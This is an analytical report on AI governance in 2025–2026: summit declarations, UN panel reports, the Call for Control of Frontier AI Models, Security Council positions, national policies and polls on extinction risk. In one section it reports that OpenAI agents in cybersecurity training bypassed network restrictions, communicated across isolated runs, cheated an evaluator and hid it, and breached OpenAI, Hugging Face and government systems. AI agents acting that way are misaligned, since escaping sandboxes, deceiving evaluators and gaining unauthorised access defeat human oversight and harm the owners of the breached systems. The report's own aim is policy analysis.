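The third summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and its hosts replaced "safety" in the title with "action". About 60 countries and international organisations, though not the US or the UK, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Their priorities were access for poorer countries, trustworthy systems, competition between companies, good jobs and a smaller environmental footprint. The statement gave jobs more prominence than any earlier summit text had, and the signatories planned to study how AI changes work. In a brief passage on safety, they commended the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing only one specific danger, the threat to reliable information.

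The declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later hardly mentions danger. The copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven themes, which include access to computing, the use of AI in science, economic growth and energy efficiency. It doesn't contain the words "risk", "safety" or "human rights". A short section on "secure and trusted" AI recommends voluntary measures by industry. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, usually to describe a new platform or set of principles. The declaration mentions workers only as people who need new skills.

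This was also the summit declaration with the broadest support. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February, and the embassy's list has since grown to 89, made up of 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. The US, China, Russia and the UK are all on the list.

Of the 28 countries that had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. So many governments are unlikely to have stopped worrying about frontier AI in just over two years. India, the new host, wanted a summit about sharing the benefits of AI.

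Many countries have good reason to want access to frontier AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, most of them in the global South. In 2025 the US had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had another 15%. A government without such computers can do little to make frontier models safer, but it can bargain for access to them.

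### The UN's scientists and the Global Dialogue

Governments promised in the Global Digital Compact to create the scientific panel and a regular conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which limits them to non-military AI. The panel's first report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

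The panel has 40 members from all regions of the world, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and has long campaigned against disinformation. The panel's preliminary report appeared in July 2026. Its summary opens with AI's potential benefits and the speed of its progress, then turns to risks, starting with harms that are already happening. These include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, persuasive falsehoods, cyberattacks, and chatbots whose flattery has contributed to serious mental health crises, some of them fatal.

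The summary turns to future risks only after these. It warns that AI's abilities are growing faster than the methods for managing its risks and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples are amateurs who use AI maliciously, in fields from fraud to biotechnology, and highly autonomous systems that nobody knows how to control reliably. A later chapter explains why control could become harder. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress towards systems that might outsmart the people in charge of them.

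The panel also makes an argument about racing that the governments at Bletchley left out, suggesting that quick, coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a "race to the bottom" between competing companies and countries. But its members do not represent their governments, so the report is better evidence of what governments have heard from scientists than of why governments act. The panel also says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about some questions, including the extent of the danger from AI-assisted biological attacks and the effects of AI on jobs.

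For a general audience, the UN emphasised harms people are more likely to recognise. UN India's *AI explained* lists deeper inequality, misinformation and threats to human rights first among the things that could go wrong without safeguards.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. About 1,500 people attended, according to 每经网's Chinese news report *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026). The meeting's four themes were the opportunities and effects of AI, capacity-building and the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Guterres named similar priorities in his opening speech: safety, human rights, capacity-building and transparency, as Wang (2026) reports in *首届“人工智能治理全球对话”聚焦机遇与合作*.

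In that speech, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), Guterres wanted any future agreement to put safety first, "especially the safety of children", who need protection from manipulation and abuse. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said that 99% of deepfake content was reportedly sexually suggestive and that 96% targeted women and girls. The panel's report gives the proportion of deepfake videos that target women and girls as about 99%, so the numbers are probably less reliable than they sound. Xinhua is the Chinese state's news agency, and China has promoted capacity-building at the UN for years, so Xinhua's account may give more room to the digital divide than other delegates would have.

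### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

By September the discussion had moved towards control, mainly because of the incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

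The panel released the brief on 21 September, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The report by Bengio and colleagues sets a higher bar, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The same phrase can therefore refer to a temporary problem at one company or to the permanent end of human authority.

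The panel did not estimate how likely the severe kind is or when it might happen. It argued that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones.

It also gave two reasons for cooperation that don't depend on extinction. A failure in one company's systems can spread across borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The second reason resembles the case for sharing near-miss reports in aviation, where a fault that one airline sees only once may have occurred twenty times across the industry. A country benefits from sharing incident reports even if it doesn't trust anyone else to slow AI development. The panel went further, suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security".

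Leaders from several continents published a joint appeal the same day, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It begins with AI's potential to improve lives, then turns to "serious risks to safety and security". The leaders mention AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They name no company, but the description closely fits the OpenAI incident. They also cite warnings from scientists and executives that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage it. Their central demand is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

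They ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

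The last request is the most ambitious. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered an international agency but left it for later, in case the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The leaders behind the Call evidently thought it was time to reconsider it, though they asked states only to explore the idea. Crossing a threshold would be illegal under MIRI's draft treaty, whereas under the Call it would lead to a meeting. The Call does not define the thresholds or settle what states should do once they have met.

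Without agreed thresholds, the institution would have to rely on the companies' own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had noted in July that developers still define these themselves, with no standard method of evaluation and no outside verification. An agreed definition would therefore be an achievement even if it led only to a meeting.

On 21 September the Call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were heads of state or government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. News reports gave higher country totals, probably because they counted names, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September, and Aguirre counted 22 countries two days later. The US, China,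 the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

Guterres moved in the same direction that week, calling for "responsible pacing" of AI and warning against killer robots in his farewell address to world leaders, as Aguirre recounts. None of the priorities he had set out in Geneva concerned the speed of development. "Responsible pacing" is well short of a pause and leaves open who should set the pace, but the head of the UN had now suggested that AI might be developing too fast.

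### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six governments signed another appeal. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had also signed the September Call. Ten companies joined them, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved in the summer's incident, also signed. So did four civil society groups, including LawZero, represented by Bengio. The declaration remained open to other signatories after that date.

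This text comes closer than any since Seoul to naming how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They give particular attention to dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

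However, the signatories present safety mainly as a condition for using more AI. They say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and they call advanced AI an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress. They say they are cooperating because frontier models cross borders and no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They cite the September Call and the Security Council's 23 September meeting on AI as groundwork.

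The signatories make the practical commitments to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They also promise to comply with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. These commitments are more detailed than the September Call, but national authorities still decide how strict the standards should be.

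### Which harms the texts name

The table compares the stated concerns. "Main" marks a text's dominant concern, and a dash means the text barely covers the subject or omits it.

| Text | Extinction or existential risk | Loss of control | Misuse | Rights and bias | Misinformation | Jobs | Development or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | – ("catastrophic" harm) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
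| Seoul, 2024 | – ("severe" risks) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | – | – | Yes (repression) | Main | Yes (public debate) | – | – |
| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact, 2024 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Main |
| Paris summit, 2025 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Main |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes (skills) | Main |
| UN panel's report, July 2026 | – ("catastrophic outcomes") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
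| September Call, 2026 | – | Main | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 (preamble and first commitment) | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |

None of these texts uses the word "extinction". The Indian news site Onmanorama (2026) described the UN panel's report as a warning about risks to "the human species", but that phrase isn't in the report's main text.

The governments at Bletchley chose the word "catastrophic", which covers extinction without committing signatories to the view that AI could cause it. A government worried only about a large cyberattack could therefore sign alongside one worried about human extinction. "Loss of control" is similarly flexible, as the two definitions show.

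Every text except the Council of Europe's treaty mentions development or access, even the September Call, which says stricter oversight should not widen the gap between countries. Fewer than half of the texts mention jobs. One likely reason is that governments can deal with most job losses at home.

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena analysed 84 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60 and privacy in 47. The harms were chiefly discrimination, invasion of privacy and physical injury. The sample is broader than a set of agreements between states, and the documents predate ChatGPT, so the study cannot show how governments reacted to the 2023 warnings about extinction. It does suggest that AI governance was usually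 discussed in terms of rights and fairness before loss of control became a prominent concern.

### What the stated reasons reveal about motives

A joint declaration shows what wording its signatories could all accept, which can differ a good deal from what each of them believes. Of the 20 countries behind the September Call, which is devoted to keeping AI under control, 16 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months earlier. That declaration does not contain the word "risk". The incident at OpenAI explains some of the difference between the texts, but the two groups also had different hosts, members and purposes.

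Von der Leyen, for example, quoted the extinction warning in a 2023 speech of her own, which needed nobody else's agreement. In 2026 she signed the Call, which doesn't contain the warning, though nothing suggests she had come to think it was wrong.

A government's signature on a joint text that doesn't mention extinction is only weak evidence that it doesn't take the risk seriously. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a given government privately takes extinction seriously. If it does, it will still sign such a text nine times out of ten, because other countries would object to mentioning extinction or because the word might alarm voters. If it doesn't, it will always sign. After the government has signed, the chance that it takes extinction seriously is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.70), or about 28%, only slightly lower than before.

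What a government spends money on is better evidence that it takes extinction seriously than the reasons it gives. Suppose that 30% of governments take extinction seriously, and that half of them would pay for an institute to test frontier models, but only a tenth of the others would. If a government pays for one, the probability that it takes extinction seriously rises from 30% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.07), or about 68%. These numbers are invented, but the comparison holds as long as worried governments are much more likely than others to spend the money. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, after committing £100 million to the taskforce from which the institute grew. But a country might also pay for such an institute to attract AI companies or to gain influence over the rules.

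Mentions of loss of control need the same caution as silence about extinction, because several of the texts that name it share a contributor, Bengio. He chaired the scientific assessment that the Bletchley countries commissioned, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the Paris Call on behalf of LawZero. This overlap does not weaken the evidence about the OpenAI incident, which the panel drew from the companies' own disclosures and an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR. But it means the return of the phrase in 2026 is not the result of many governments separately reaching the same conclusion.

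Most signatories of the September Call also had little to lose by signing. Mandatory testing would mainly burden the companies that build frontier models, and nearly all of those are in the United States and China. A prime minister whose country has no such company can demand strict tests without losing investment or a lead over a rival. A signature from Washington or Beijing would be much more informative, because that government would be accepting limits on companies it regards as national assets.

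## Why do some governments put other motives first?

Most governments that put other motives first still accept that AI could be very dangerous. The main exception is the United States, where President Trump has called the existential threat a hoax, though his administration takes some lesser dangers seriously. China, the European Union and many developing countries put development, rights or fair access first. Governments presented several of these positions on 23 September 2026 in the UN Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security.

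### The Security Council meeting

The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France called the meeting after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

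Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

Their requests were milder than their warnings. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities, a fast incident-reporting system, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse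 and loss of control, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Eleven days earlier he had asked AI companies to slow down, but his proposals to the Council were mostly about testing and information.

Both men said voluntary restraint by companies was not enough, as Swartz (2026) reports in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called for governments to license frontier AI.

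Clément Delangue, the co-founder of Hugging Face, instead thought the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents do, and he wanted more open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that fear and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so more open-source AI would suit it, but he was the only speaker whose company had suffered such an attack.

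Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the executives' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". The American delegate rejected new global structures. China's ambassador wanted equal weight for development and security, and Pakistan's foreign minister feared that safety would become a pretext for exclusion. Russia's delegate agreed that people must keep control of AI but said that each state should choose its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting.

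The Council could not have imposed limits on the leading AI powers anyway, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its resolutions.

### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure. He had also rejected UN control of AI there a year earlier, as the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts. The day before Kratsios's more recent remarks, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes a social media post in which Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI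 needed was a president with a high IQ.

The administration is less dismissive in its written policy. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House acknowledged that the most powerful systems might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and nuclear weapons. It wanted government experts to test frontier models for these dangers. It also described a race for global dominance in AI and complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules or let Chinese companies shape standards.

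In June 2026 the US State Department added a Declaration on AI Opportunity. Jacob Helberg, who presented it, argued that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The department wanted partnerships among free-market economies instead of a worldwide framework.

At home, the administration relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, six days after the Council meeting. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed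 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The United States wants auditors, which suggests that it sees some danger. It has also discussed a system with China for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. So the United States publicly doubts the risk of extinction and accepts that misuse and serious incidents can happen, but rejects international control over either.

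There is a serious case for this position. If an uncontrolled AI is a remote possibility and a Chinese military advantage is likely, a country should guard against the military advantage first. A UN body could not force its way into a Chinese laboratory, while American companies would probably face scrutiny from courts, journalists and their own employees if they broke an agreement. International rules can also serve purposes other than safety. At the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, the US, then under a different president, warned against using AI to censor or repress people. The current administration can reasonably worry about giving governments that do this a say over American models.

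But a lead over China does not stop an American system from escaping, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Trump also told the General Assembly that the US was ahead of China "by a lot". If he was right, the US could slow down for a while without losing its lead. The voluntary accord also gives other countries no part in enforcing companies' promises, though they would bear much of the harm if a company broke them. Beijing will also not be reassured by an audit whose results it never sees.

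The American position also depends on who is president. Antony Blinken, secretary of state under President Biden, chaired a Council meeting on AI in 2024 and said the technology could threaten international peace and security. According to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, his examples were more destructive cyberattacks and the surveillance of journalists. They did not include extinction, so even a government much friendlier to international rules made its case by citing more familiar dangers.

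### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

The US gave no detailed explanation for not signing the summit's statement, which China signed, but Vice President JD Vance made US objections fairly clear in his speech there. He said he had come to talk about opportunity and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to European rules on online content and cautioned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

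A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Washington. Some observers doubted this, since the government was also trying to stay on good terms with a new president. But within days, consistent with its stated concern about national security, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech.

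The US seems to have thought that such agreements went too far, while Britain said this one did too little about the most serious dangers. Counting signatures would hide this difference, because both countries refused to sign.

By September 2026 Britain's position had moved a long way from America's. Miliband promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to produce a single set of global principles and standards. Britain accepts the risk and wants international rules, yet it was not among the signatories of the September Call or the original signatories of the Paris Call in November. This is possibly because Britain hopes to bring the US into the G20 talks, and a text that Trump had already rejected would be a poor start.

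### The European Union

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it was mainly concerned with products and rights, and the EU added other concerns later. The final law bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data, document how the system works and provide for human oversight before they sell it, much as a manufacturer must show that a lift or a medical device is safe.

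ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". This means harm that could spread widely through the EU because of a model's unusual abilities or reach. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

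In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. It names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU therefore recognizes the risk, and von der Leyen supported more international cooperation when she signed the September Call. But Europe treats loss of control as one of several dangers a company must manage to sell a model, not as a reason to stop building.

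The rules took effect in a different order from the one in which lawmakers added them. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the rules for most high-risk uses were due to start. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, largely because technical standards were not ready and companies complained about the burden. Developers of frontier models therefore had legal duties about loss of control before employers had most of their duties about biased hiring software.

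The best argument for starting with rights is that the victims already exist. A court can hear from someone who lost a job offer because of a faulty algorithm, and the law has long dealt with discrimination and unsafe products. If the Commission had waited for experts to agree on the probability of extinction, it might never have proposed anything. Once a regulator has staff and powers and regularly inspects AI companies, lawmakers can extend its work to greater dangers, as they did after ChatGPT.

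However, product law has a gap when a system is dangerous before anyone sells it. The OpenAI agents, for example, escaped during training and tests. The AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so a model that an American laboratory keeps for its own use may fall outside it. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

The EU has no seat on the UN Security Council. But Slovenia, then a Council member, issued a statement there on AI and international security at the end of 2025, with support from France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as recognising both AI's potential and significant risks from its irresponsible use.

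### China

China has acknowledged in some detail that humans could lose control of AI. Its first AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, listed the possibility that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The authorities released a third version with an updated classification of risks on 14 September 2026, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).

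China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said much less about this at the Council nine days later. According to Xinhua's Chinese account of the speech, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's risks, and warned about terrorists and criminal gangs. Fu did say that humans must always keep the final decision, but he was talking about military AI, which is a different problem from keeping control of a superintelligence.

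He spent more of the speech on access to technology. He said that every country has the right to choose its own AI products, and that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. He was almost certainly thinking of the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. At another Council debate on 24 November, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu warned in the same debate against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers.

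Unlike the US, China wants international governance of AI. It proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and has since led the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Fu also wants the UN to be the main channel for global rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

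China acknowledges the risk, but it gives development and sovereignty at least equal weight, and Fu proposed no limit on how fast Chinese companies may advance. The best argument for these priorities is that a country will not accept restrictions from rivals who are already trying to hold it back. Chinese leaders have good reason to suspect that a cap on computing power would preserve the American lead. If all countries shared the benefits first, more of them would have something to lose from an accident and more reason to trust the rules.

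This argument also serves Chinese interests. Developing countries are a majority in the UN, and China offers many of them technology and infrastructure. Fu supports open-source AI, which helps Chinese companies reach foreign users. That position is harder to reconcile with firm human control, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### Developing countries

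AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Many speakers from poorer countries wanted to know who would own the technology and who would make the rules.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to the argument for a treaty. He told the Council that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely, and that no company or country could manage the risks alone (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality*, 2026). He took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He wanted decisions made in UN forums open to every country, and announced that Pakistan was joining the Chinese-led organisation as a founding member.

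The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which also has a seat on the Council, put participation first. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to treating poorer countries as "mere users" of what others had designed, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The country mines much of the world's cobalt, and its prime minister linked that to AI infrastructure in a speech to the General Assembly. South Africa also linked its minerals to its demand for a say in the rules.

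Other governments spoke in the General Assembly rather than the Council, and they did not all agree:

- Nigeria was close to doubting the risk. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," its vice president said, though he accepted that people could use AI to wage war.
- India defended each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own priorities.
- Argentina objected to regulation in general. President Javier Milei promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.
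- Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.

Apart from Nigeria and Argentina, these governments mostly ranked access to AI or a say in its rules above the danger without dismissing the danger. South Africa signed the September Call three days before its foreign minister asked for an African role in making the rules, so a government can make both demands.

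A poor country might rank access to AI first even if it takes extinction seriously. Suppose a country of 100 million people could lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million through a costly diplomatic campaign. That would save 100 of its own citizens on average. If spending the same money on AI-assisted diagnosis would save 1,000 of them, the government would fund diagnosis instead. The campaign would be better for the world as a whole, since it would save more than 8,000 lives on average among 8.2 billion people. These numbers are invented, but a country without a frontier AI company does have little influence over the risk and much more over its own hospitals.

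The size of the benefits is uncertain. The World Bank has said AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates a gain for sub-Saharan Africa of about 4% over ten years under the right conditions, or roughly 0.4% a year, which would be worthwhile but would not transform the region.

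The fear that control by a few states would widen inequality is well founded. If an agreement shut out newcomers, as MIRI's draft might, most of the profits and tax revenue would go to the United States and China. Countries that supply minerals and data would then have to buy the finished product. The leading powers might also, understandably, withhold a model that is good at hacking, which would leave poorer countries without the best means of defending their own banks and power grids. Even a say in decisions would be of little help to a government that had no experts to test the companies' claims.

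Without an agreement, though, the same few companies would probably still dominate, and an AI that escaped their control would also endanger countries that had no part in building it. The complaint is therefore much stronger against an agreement written by two or three governments than against limits themselves. Negotiators could offer access to safe models, computing power and training in return for restraint.

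The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a bargain of this kind. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons for the time being and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the others gave up the right to acquire them and got help with civilian nuclear energy. Nearly every country eventually joined. India refused because it considered the treaty discriminatory, Pakistan stayed out because India did, and both now have nuclear weapons.

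## How many people think AI could end humanity?

In American polls from 2026, the share of people who see AI as a threat to humanity's survival ranges from 27% to 73%. Much of the gap arises because some pollsters ask whether extinction is likely, while others ask whether people are concerned about it or how big the risk is. Answers to the question with the longest record have varied much less. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned AI would end the human race, compared with 45% in April 2026.

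### The polls of September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, 11% were not concerned at all, and 2% gave no answer. More respondents worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so by themselves.

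Politico instead asked how large the risk is. Its polling firm, Public First, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

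News reports combined the top three answers into a majority of 63%. The largest of those three groups chose "moderate", and people who see a moderate risk are not necessarily terrified. Without that group, the figure is 37%. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, matches the formula for a simple random sample of this size, so it does not account for weighting.

Two more polls from that month covered the dangers of AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from a single fatal accident to extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September,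 though some of them may have been thinking of their jobs.

### The warnings from company staff

All four polls came out within weeks of the most public warnings yet from AI company staff. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on the public reaction, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and that the next day Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

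Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed it. Coxon told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at property in the countryside. When asked on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, President Trump said he was not.

Public First began its survey the day after Amodei's essay appeared, following a week of warnings about AI. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

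It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed anyone's mind. SmarterArticles concludes that belief "rose on cue", comparing Politico's 63% with an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But respondents in 2025 judged how likely the outcome was, while those in 2026 could call the risk "moderate". If only "significant" and "almost certain" count as equivalent to "likely", belief fell from 53% to 37%. The questions are too different to show a change in either direction. The 2025 survey does show that belief in the danger was already widespread a year before the warnings.

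### The same question since 2023

Tracking a trend requires asking the same question each time. The longest series begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a question that ends "will cause the end of the human race on Earth?" YouGov asked it again that November and has repeated it several times since. The table shows four of the results.

| Date | Americans surveyed | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not very concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure | Very or somewhat concerned |
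|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 23% | 17% | 13% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 11% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | – | – | – | 36% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 22% | 16% | 18% | 45% |

The 2024 reading, from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, differs from the others. It was 7 points below the previous reading and 9 points below the next, and both gaps are larger than sampling error would normally produce. Still, it is one survey of about a thousand people. The share who were very concerned was the same in April 2026 as in November 2023, although AI had improved greatly in between.

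The conditions were not quite identical. In 2026, the question came last of the 30 that YouGov published from the survey (YouGov, 2026). Respondents had already rated their concern about ten harms drawn from a list of 15, such as deepfakes and harmful weapons. Rating these harms might make people more worried, or it might make extinction seem far-fetched by comparison. A larger share of respondents were very concerned about each harm on the list than about extinction, ranging from 37% for social bias to 63% for deepfakes.

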